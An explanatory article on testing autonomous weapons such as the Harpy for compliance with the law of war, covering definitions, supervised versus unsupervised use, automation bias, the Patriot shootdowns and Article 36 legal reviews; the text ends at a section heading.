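# Testing autonomous weapons for legal compliance before approval for use with a supervising human or with none

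## What has to be proved before a weapon may choose its own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades. The law of war puts its duties on people, chiefly the commanders who plan attacks and the soldiers who carry them out. When a weapon selects the targets, those people have to rely on evidence, gathered in advance, of how it behaves. Testing for legal compliance produces that evidence, which a government needs before approving the weapon for use, whether supervised by a person who can stop it or unsupervised.

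The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is an early example. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The Harpy homes in on radars' radio emissions. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. It is also "fire and forget", so the crew need do nothing after launch. According to IAI's product page, a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

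A commander who launches a Harpy therefore knows what kind of object it will attack, but perhaps not which one, where or when. Before switching it on, the commander needs to know which signals the seeker accepts as an enemy radar, and how often it mistakes other emitters, such as a civilian airport's radar, for one. The commander also needs to know how far the weapon can fly, how long it keeps searching, what it does if the radar goes silent during the dive, and whether a cheap decoy transmitter could draw it onto a house. Nobody can learn these things by inspecting the weapon on the ground, so someone has to test it in conditions close enough to real ones for the results to apply.

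The official who approves such a weapon must decide what the tests have to show, what the results must be compared with and how good they must be, and how these requirements change when no person is watching who could stop the weapon in time. The tests have to catch more errors when there is no supervisor, because a supervisor may catch some that the tests missed.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

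States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The wording at the head of this section follows the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and covers both weapons that an operator can override and weapons that nobody supervises. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, use nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They leave out the word "lethal", which diplomats often add, because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and a weapon can do harm without killing anyone.

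The US wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The department does not appear to have published a new text since. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, testing only the drone or missile would leave out much of the weapon.

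Semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, may do a good deal by themselves but engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft as such a group, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The Harpy is autonomous by that test because its crew choose a class of object and the weapon finds the individual radar.

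Other cases are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the US definitions whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they searched for the tanks one by one. Testers need an answer because drones that search for single tanks must be able to tell them from other vehicles in the area, which is harder than following an operator's choice of formation.

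Approval has to cover how a weapon will be used, including whether a person approves each target, watches with the power to stop the attack, or is absent, because the same hardware can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of procedure could make it autonomous without any change to the machine. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, automatically detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents it as a fielded autonomous weapon, but it does not meet the definition if a marine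 still has to choose the target.

### The rules that govern each attack

Three rules of the law of war apply to every attack, with any weapon. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. Their core also binds states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. For a radar-hunting weapon, distinction is largely a matter of recognising signals, but an object's legal status can also depend on its use. An airport radar is normally civilian, but it may become a military objective if the enemy starts using it to direct air defences, even though its signal might stay the same.

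Proportionality permits some harm to civilians in an attack on a lawful target, but forbids the attack if the harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A seeker that homes on radio emissions can detect a radar, but it cannot estimate the harm to civilians nearby or how much the radar still matters to the battle. A person has to make the judgement beforehand, from what is known of the area, and then keep the weapon within the place and period for which the judgement holds.

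Precautions are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rules. The duty to cancel or suspend is hard to meet when a weapon works alone. If the crew cannot recall it, the people who launch it must either limit the attack so tightly that little can change before it ends, or rely on the weapon to break off by itself, in which case someone has to test whether it does.

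Boulanin and colleagues trace the difficulty to two features of these weapons. Developers give the weapon a target profile, a set of characteristics that its sensors and software can recognise, and anything in its surroundings that matches the profile triggers an attack. People also decide to use force further in advance than they would with older weapons, based on assumptions about future circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to those responsible. Each of these abilities depends at least partly on test evidence. A commander can foresee how a weapon will behave in a town only if someone has studied how it behaves in towns, and a limit on the search area protects civilians only if trials have shown that the weapon stays inside it.

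Trials also cannot settle the disagreement over whether the law of war requires human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the law can be read purely as a set of limits on effects, which allows any mixture of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. On this reading, good enough test results could in principle justify handing the whole decision to a machine. The law can also be read as requiring people to make evaluations and judgements. Test evidence is still necessary on this reading, but even a weapon with a perfect test record would be unlawful wherever its use left out a judgement that the law reserves for a person. Boulanin and colleagues find that existing law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it demands.

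### Verification, validation, and test and evaluation

Engineers divide the proof into two parts. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that a system built to that specification does what is needed in real use. Developers and then military users run trials, called test and evaluation, that supply evidence for both.

A weapon can pass verification and still fail validation, as an invented example shows. Suppose an army orders a radar-hunting weapon and specifies that its seeker must recognise at least 95 per cent of the signals in a library of 400 recordings of enemy air-defence radars. The developers play the recordings to the seeker, which recognises 392 of them, or 98 per cent, so the weapon passes verification. A test team then takes it to a range and sets up an ordinary airport radar near the search area. The weapon dives on the airport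 radar because its signal resembles one of the recordings. The weapon fails validation even though it meets its specification, because the army set no limit on how many other emitters the seeker could mistake for enemy radars.

Testing the weapon on 4,000 recordings of enemy radars would only have given the developers a more precise figure for the wrong quantity. The remedy is to rewrite the specification so that it limits false identifications and lists the civilian emitters the weapon must ignore, and then to verify the weapon again. Many breaches of the rule of distinction would probably happen because nobody had written the legal duty into the specification.

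The US directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation, although its glossary defines neither term. The tests are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. The Department of Defense also defines failure broadly enough to include human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. If an enemy decoy lures a weapon onto a farm, that is a failure even if every component worked as designed. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

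Verification and validation also have other meanings that can mislead. In arms control, verification means checking whether states are keeping a treaty, for example by sending inspectors to count missiles. Here it means collecting engineering evidence about a weapon, which a state usually does for its own equipment. In machine learning, a validation dataset is a set of examples that developers use to measure a model's learning and adjust its settings during training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers user tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, uses the term this way. A model can do well on its validation dataset before anyone has validated the weapon, because those examples come from the same population as the training data and may not look much like a battlefield.

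### From specification to fielding

The armed service that wants a new weapon usually starts by specifying what it must do, against which targets and in what conditions. The contractor designs the weapon and tests the parts, then the whole. Government teams run developmental tests to find faults while the design can still change. Operational tests then show whether military users can do their job with the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who tries to defeat it. The US Department of Defense's general rules for operational testing are in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

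Lawyers also examine whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to conduct this review. Some autonomous weapons need approval from the Department of Defense's most senior officials. For these, the department wants a preliminary legal review before formal development begins and a completed one before fielding. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations rather than tests or exercises.

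All of this applies to a rifle or a guided missile too, but with an autonomous weapon more depends on the early steps. A gunner who sees a school bus in the sights will hold fire, even though no specification for the gun mentions school buses. People routinely make up for gaps in a specification, often without noticing. When nobody makes the final choice, anything left out of the specification may go unnoticed until the weapon is in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this as a transfer of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. These flaws limit verification, which can be no better than the specification behind it.

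Machine learning makes testing harder. In conventional software, programmers write the decision rules and a reviewer can read them. A trained model derives its rules from patterns in data, so the choice of training data becomes part of the design. If the training images contain few ambulances, the model may be poor at recognising ambulances, and a reviewer could not discover this by reading the code. The Department of Defense manual also notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so developers who retrain a model cannot assume that earlier test results still hold. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or generative AI. A weapon that used either would still have to undergo operational testing, but without procedures written for that technology.

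For these reasons, the US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing early in the design how people and machine work together, whether operators trust the system to the right degree, and whether it behaves in ways that nobody planned. Its stated reason is to avoid costly rework, but early testing also makes legal problems easier to fix. If developmental tests show that a seeker cannot tell an ambulance from an armoured car, the army can still change the sensor or rule out use near roads. Once the weapon is in production, the army has fewer options and stronger reasons to accept the fault. CNAS (2025), another Washington research institute, likewise treats safety as a task for the whole life of the system, which no single part of the organisation that buys and uses it can handle alone.

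Testing continues after a weapon is fielded. A software update that adds a new radar to the seeker's library may also make the seeker more likely to mistake a civilian radar for a military one. The enemy may change its transmitters, or the army may send the weapon to a more crowded region than its testers had in mind. Approval to attack radars in open desert would be weak support for launching the same weapon over a city. The Department of Defense requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, and it requires commanders to use the weapon consistently with its testing and approval.

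## How supervised use differs from unsupervised use

A weapon approved for supervised use has two safeguards: its ability to pick lawful targets, and a person's ability to stop it when it picks a wrong one. The official who approves it needs evidence about both.

Three terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US policy term for such a weapon is "operator-supervised". With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and no one is watching who could stop it in time.

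A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs approval to attack, so it does not fire if the operator falls asleep. A supervised weapon, which has a human "on the loop", would keep attacking. The supervisor is on the loop only if they can stop an attack in time. Someone who watches an attack on a screen but cannot stop it before the warhead goes off is out of the loop.

### Where the terms come from

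In engineering, a control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring and correcting, as when a thermostat switches the heating on and off. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to a 1965 study for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human and those without. By 2009 the military wanted a term for people who only watch. That year, the US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", because unmanned aircraft would one day react in microseconds or less. The plan still called for people to be able to override an aircraft, or change its level of autonomy, at any moment of a mission.

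Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, defined all three categories and called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The ban would cover weapons with a human out of the loop and weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots, similarly argued in an article that Human Rights Watch cites that an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp" provides no effective oversight.

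The first US directive on autonomy in weapons appeared in the same month. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its terms to the directive's, whose term "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons. The directive required that operators of supervised weapons be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" (quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*).

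### The 2026 dispute over definitions

These differences became a public dispute in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both formerly worked on such policy at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the break was partly due to the difference between "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's own term.

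Definitions differ on how to classify a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to press a stop button. The Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon. Under Anthropic's wording, it is probably not fully autonomous, since a human is involved. Under the definition in *Losing Humanity*, the answer depends on whether the sailor could really stop the gun, and finding that out requires testing the sailor and the gun together.

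Pentagon representatives have added to the confusion by often assuring audiences that department policy will always keep a human in the loop, but Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out that the policy has never required one. The directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 apparently dropped even that requirement.

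Some specialists would rather drop the loop terms. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argues in War on the Rocks that they falsely suggest continuous oversight. DiNapoli objects that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity lets manufacturers describe a weapon however suits them. Saxon (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that IAI told him there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, while its publicity described the Harpy as finding and attacking radars autonomously.

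For testing, "the loop" is largely unambiguous if it covers a single attack, from when the weapon selects a target until nobody can call the attack off. A person who acts within that period is in or on the loop. Someone who only planned the mission the day before is not, because they cannot stop the attack.

### Hard cases

A weapon can move between supervised and unsupervised use during a mission. Suppose a ship's gun opens fire two seconds after it selects a target. A sailor needs one second to see the new symbol on the screen, four to work out that it is a friendly helicopter and one to press the stop button. The sailor presses the button four seconds after the gun opens fire, and so is out of the loop for the first burst. The sailor can still stop the gun before it fires at a second helicopter, and could have switched it off beforehand if someone had announced the flight.

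*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving supervisors at least five seconds to decide, with exceptions for time-critical defence. The exception would probably cover this gun. Five seconds would not have saved the helicopter, which suggests that the minimum should come from measurements on each weapon and its display rather than one figure for all weapons.

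One person may also supervise too many weapons. If each of fifty drones selects a target every ten minutes, the supervisor faces five selections a minute. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor can check only three of them, and the other two attacks go ahead unchecked. In practice the problem is worse, because targets tend to appear in groups. Under the Air Force's 2009 plan, a single pilot would command a swarm, and Saxon argues that larger and faster swarms will make human reasoning during an attack nearly impossible. An approval for supervised use should therefore state how many weapons one person may supervise and how fast those weapons may select targets.

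A supervised drone that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link is attacking unsupervised, so testers have to measure how quickly it stops. A drone that checks for a signal every ten seconds could attack unsupervised for almost ten seconds. The Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to break off or get more input from its operator, and without a link it can only break off. But if a drone always breaks off when it loses its link, the enemy can protect any target with a jammer. An army that wants its drones to keep attacking under jamming has to approve them for unsupervised use and demand the evidence needed for that approval.

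Many weapons, like the Altius drone, can work in more than one mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells and fits more than one US definition depending on its setting. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* describes missile defences that automatically run a sequence of interceptions once an operator has authorised them. Such weapons need an approval for each mode and tests of the switch between modes. These tests should include checking which mode the weapon returns to after a restart and whether tired operators know which mode it is in.

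### What a supervisor has to do

Supervision works as a safeguard only if the person notices that the weapon has selected a wrong target, understands what is wrong, decides to stop the attack, and gets the stop command to the weapon in time. Testers have to measure each of these steps with the kind of soldiers who will supervise the weapon, because the engineers who built it know its weak points and will catch errors that a new operator would miss.

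Testing whether an operator notices wrong target selections is hard because real errors are rare. If 2 per cent of selections are wrong, an operator has to watch about 2,500 selections to see 50 errors. Testers could save time by making every fifth selection wrong, but operators would soon expect errors and watch more closely than they would on a quiet night at a real base.

How well an operator understands the weapon's choice of target depends largely on the display. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 working paper, want the weapon to give operators information they can understand, including the reason it is about to act. They concede that deep neural networks mostly cannot do this, and that defences that must react in a split second may need a simpler scheme, such as colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a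 known missile. A tester can pause an exercise and ask the operator what the weapon is about to attack and why. An operator who can say only that the symbol is red has noticed that the weapon selected a target but does not understand the selection.

Whether the operator then decides to stop the attack depends partly on whether they feel they have the authority to do so. A young soldier may hesitate to overrule a system that has been right all week, especially if a mistaken veto could let a missile through to the barracks. Exercises therefore need to give vetoes consequences, as a real battle would. The last step, getting the weapon to stop, is mostly an engineering problem. Testers measure the time from the press of the button until the weapon breaks off, over both a working radio link and a jammed one, and find the point in a missile's flight after which it can no longer turn away.

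### What supervision is worth in numbers

These steps determine how many wrong attacks supervision prevents. Suppose a weapon wrongly selects a target in 2 per cent of cases. The supervisor notices and understands 80 per cent of these errors and decides to stop those attacks, but the veto arrives in time for only half of them. In 10,000 selections, 200 are wrong. The supervisor notices 160 and stops 80, so 120 wrong attacks go through. Supervision therefore lowers the error rate from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

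In general, the share of selections that end in a wrong attack is *e* × (1 − *n* × *u* × *d* × *t*). Here *e* is the weapon's own error rate, and *n*, *u*, *d* and *t* are the chances that the supervisor notices the error, understands it, decides to intervene and acts in time. Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. The example sets *u* and *d* to 1, which is optimistic. If both were 0.9, the supervisor would stop only 65 of the 200 errors.

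| Situation | Errors noticed | Vetoes in time, of those noticed | Wrong attacks per 10,000 selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | none | none | 200 |
| Supervisor in the example | 80% | 50% | 120 |
| Same, but every error noticed | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Same, but every veto in time | 80% | 100% | 40 |
| Saturation attack | 20% | 10% | 196 |

For this weapon, a faster stop command would help far more than a more alert supervisor. An army that tested only whether its operators spotted errors would miss this, and might spend money on training instead of a better radio.

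The last row describes a saturation attack, in which the enemy sends too many missiles or drones at once for the defenders to deal with each one individually. The supervisor notices 40 of the 200 errors and stops four. These figures are invented, but it is hard to dispute that a supervisor would stop few of the errors in such an attack. Yet armed forces particularly want supervised weapons for this situation. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive let supervised weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version also exempts some supervised weapons aimed at materiel from senior review, as Breaking Defense reported.

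There may be good reasons for such exceptions, but the presence of a supervisor is a weak one. A gun that fires at fast objects diving towards a warship on the open sea puts few civilians at risk. Its use is acceptable mainly because it is limited to those targets and surroundings, and the tests should concentrate on them. The same gun would be much harder to justify near a busy airport, even with the same supervisor.

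The calculation also leaves out vetoes of correct attacks. If the supervisor wrongly stops 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct selections out of 10,000, he or she will stop 98 lawful attacks and 80 wrong ones, so more than half of the vetoes that took effect would be mistakes. A wrongful veto usually means a delay or a lost opportunity for a drone hunting parked vehicles, but with a ship's gun it may mean that a missile hits the ship. Operators who are rewarded in tests only for catching errors will veto too readily, so testers have to count both missed errors and wrongful vetoes and weigh them by their consequences.

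Multiplying the chances also assumes that the supervisor is as good at catching the weapon's mistakes as at catching any others. That may be wrong if the supervisor sees the scene through the weapon's own camera. Smoke that leads the software to mistake a school bus for an army truck may lead the supervisor to make the same mistake. Testers should therefore measure the 80 per cent on errors the weapon actually makes, rather than rely on obvious ones invented for the exercise.

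### The Patriot shootdowns and automation bias

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

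The soldiers who shot down the Tornado noticed the track, had the authority to hold fire and had enough time by the standards of air defence, but they misunderstood what they were seeing. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew had been trained on generic threats but not to spot false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. Such trust might have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 friendly aircraft flew thousands of sorties for each missile that Iraq fired, so even a low rate of misidentification put friendly crews in danger.

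Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Patriot shootdowns a tragic example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Automation bias probably contributed, but better classification criteria or a working reply from the Tornado might have prevented the first shootdown even with the same crew. Two accidents also cannot show how often operators catch such errors, because nobody investigates the flights they correctly let pass.

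Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on an experiment on the bias that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments. Many of the students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

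These figures come from students in a laboratory, not soldiers at a battery, so they should not be copied into a weapon's approval. But they show how much an untested guess can matter. If the supervisor in the calculation noticed 59 per cent of errors instead of 80 per cent, 141 wrong attacks would go through instead of 120. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the bias grows when people can only override decisions a machine has already made, as is the case for supervisors.

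*Hands on the Trigger* goes further and argues that human supervision "collapses" under realistic conditions, because automation bias, short decision times and the speed of machines turn it into rubber-stamping. The calculation for a saturation attack gives a result close to this, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. Someone watching a single slow drone over an empty sea, with a good display and a minute to think, may catch most of its errors. It is sensible to assume supervision adds nothing until trials with that weapon and its operators have measured its effect.

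### Grading human control

If supervision works for some weapons and fails for others, one rule for all of them will be too strict or too lax. Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, who works in a department of electrical engineering and information technology, therefore propose to grade human control by the type of weapon and its use. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
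- L2: a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, and a person can abort the attack.
- L5: a program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage.

One proposal sets out five levels of human control over weapons. At L1 to L3, a weapon cannot attack without a human decision. At L4, a human supervises the weapon and can intervene, and at L5 it operates without human involvement. The default for every weapon would be L1 or L2, the levels with the most human control. States could agree on exceptions through rules that specify a weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. The ability to loiter, learn or fight in a swarm is a reason for more human control because it makes a weapon harder to predict.

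In the 2020 version, L3 would be enough for targets that planners had identified in advance, or for targets of opportunity in simple surroundings such as the high seas, where limited communications bandwidth might rule out closer human control. L4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons that target objects, such as the Phalanx gun on US warships. This exception would not cover systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank missiles where many civilians are present. The 2020 version also allows L5, which the 2019 version rejected altogether, if the area and period of use are limited enough that every targeting decision can be traced reliably to a person.

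A Harpy searching a wide area for hours would fail that condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Harpy to explain why limits set before launch may not be enough, since civilians can enter the search area after the crew has launched it. They propose requiring a person to check again during the mission, which the Harpy's crew cannot do.

Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should define the human judgement it expects throughout the process of engaging a target, rather than fixate on what operators can do after activating a weapon. The Tornado case gives this argument some support, because soldiers who had to decide for themselves still killed two allies. A careful planner who confines an L5 weapon to an empty valley for ten minutes may well protect civilians better than an exhausted operator who approves every target an L3 weapon selects. Amoroso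 and Tamburrini themselves say that L3 is a poor defence against automation bias.

Still, a planner cannot see an ambulance that drives into the valley after launch. Judgement before launch and supervision during the attack catch different errors, so more of one does not fully make up for less of the other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that some people define control so broadly that an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code counts as controlling a weapon that later makes its own decisions in battle. The grades help officials decide which weapons need a supervisor, but officials still need the measurements to judge whether the supervisor will perform well.

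### The extra proof for unsupervised use

With its supervisor, the weapon in the calculation makes wrong attacks in 1.2 per cent of cases. To protect civilians as well without the supervisor, it has to cut its own error rate from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Demonstrating a difference that small takes many trials. The target would be stricter, at 0.4 per cent, if the supervisor's vetoes always arrived in time. An army that has never measured its supervisors' performance therefore cannot say how good the unsupervised weapon must be to replace them.

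Supervisors are also well placed to cut short a run of repeated errors, a danger that an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose a faulty update makes a weapon mistake every bus for a troop carrier. It carries 12 missiles and fires one every five seconds at a line of buses. A supervisor who needs 12 seconds to intervene can stop it after three missiles. Without a supervisor, it fires all 12. Approval for unsupervised use therefore requires evidence about the worst run of errors as well as the average error rate, and limits on ammunition, area and time that keep such a run short.

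Without a supervisor, the weapon must also detect when conditions have moved outside those for which it was approved, for example because fog has come down or a column of refugees has entered the area, and break off the attack without waiting for a command. Testers need to create such conditions and check that it stops. If it does not, the commander needs to set tighter limits on the attack or assign a supervisor.

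Records from years of supervised service can make a weapon look more reliable than it is. If an operator stopped 80 wrong attacks, testers should count those as the weapon's errors even though nobody was hurt. Operators may also have switched the weapon off whenever airliners were near, in which case the records contain almost nothing about how it behaves around them. Before anyone removes the supervisor, testers have to identify the situations that the supervisor kept the weapon out of and test it in those.

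## Turning the law of war into requirements that can be tested

Testers can check a weapon only against written requirements. States wrote the law of war for people, using words such as "excessive" and "feasible" that a trained officer can apply but an engineer cannot measure. The legal review of new weapons, which most states already have a duty to carry out, is the natural place to translate these words into requirements that can be tested.

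### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that the law would always prohibit must stay out of service, but reviewers can clear a weapon with restrictions if the law would prohibit only some uses. Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives incendiary weapons as an example. They are not generally banned, but Buchan argues that using them against people would break the rule against unnecessary suffering. A reviewer should therefore clear an autonomous incendiary weapon only for attacks on structures, or on vehicles with nobody in or near them.

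The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to carry out such reviews. SIPRI (2017) described how nine of them conduct their reviews: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but review new weapons anyway. The US government does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

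The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties must ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan agrees in part, reading the Conventions to require that a state review a weapon before fielding it. Article 36 also requires the state to review the weapon during early study and to check it against other branches of international law.

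States may organise the review as they like, with a standing committee or a single official. The review must cover any sensors and software integral to the weapon, such as a missile's targeting sensor. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's. Most reviews are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how thorough they are.

### Why reviewers have to examine behaviour

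Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes the usual review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers first decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review. They then look for a specific treaty ban or restriction, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Next they check the weapon's effects against the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. Finally, they may apply national policies that are stricter than the law.

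Reviewers who follow these steps do not normally consider distinction, proportionality or precautions, because those rules depend on how someone uses the weapon. This makes sense for a rifle, where the reviewer checks what the bullet does to a body and the soldier who fires it is responsible for whom it hits. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the soldier's job, and the reviewer can examine that software in advance. A reviewer who looked only at the warhead of a drone that hunts vehicles would not learn whether the drone attacks ambulances.

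The wording of Article 36 supports a wider review, because it refers to whether the protocol would prohibit the weapon's "employment", and the same protocol contains the rules on targeting. Commanders can meet their responsibility for each attack only if someone tells them which uses of the weapon are lawful, and for an autonomous weapon that depends on its behaviour. This weakens any government's argument that a weapon capable of some lawful use should pass because commanders remain responsible for how it is used.

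Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" of the software. Reviewers list the weapon's targeting tasks, along with the legal rule that governs each task and the standard it must meet. They then collect performance data and test each task in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, because the weapon may perform a task lawfully in one situation but not in another. Reviewers also decide how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for what. Australia has added this step to its guide for reviewers and in 2024 planned to trial it over one to two years.

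### Distinction as a set of limits on wrongful selection

A testable requirement names a class of protected people or objects, the conditions, and the largest share of encounters in which the weapon may wrongly select a member of that class. A specification that a weapon "shall distinguish military objectives from civilian objects" only restates the law, and no trial could show whether the weapon complies. For a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, one testable requirement might cover ambulances seen in daylight from 300 to 2,000 metres away and allow at most a stated number of wrongful selections per 10,000 encounters, depending on the standard of performance demanded. School buses, fire engines and tractors would need their own limits, as would night and smoke.

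Separate limits are necessary because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a weapon encounters 980 civilian objects, including five ambulances, and wrongly selects ten of them as targets. Its overall error rate is about 1 per cent. But if those ten include all five ambulances, perhaps because the weapon has learned to associate large boxy vehicles with troop carriers, its error rate for ambulances is 100 per cent.

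A measurable requirement can still describe the wrong thing. An army that wants an anti-vehicle mine to spare people on foot might specify that it must not explode under a load of less than 150 kg, which is much more than most people weigh. But a mine that met this specification could still kill a running child, because runners hit the ground with a force greater than their weight. Measurements have put the force exerted by a 40 kg girl running downhill barefoot at the equivalent of 167 kg, and that of a running man at 213 kg.

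Some legal categories have no reliable outward sign. A seeker might learn to recognise raised hands, but the law also protects an unconscious soldier, who from the air may look like one taking cover. A school that the enemy uses as a headquarters may look like any other school. Armies can avoid many of these problems by approving the weapon only against objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers and air-defence radars. The weapon would then not attack some lawful targets, including the school used as a headquarters. This does not remove the problem entirely, because the crew of a rocket launcher can also surrender.

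### Why "99 per cent accurate" settles nothing

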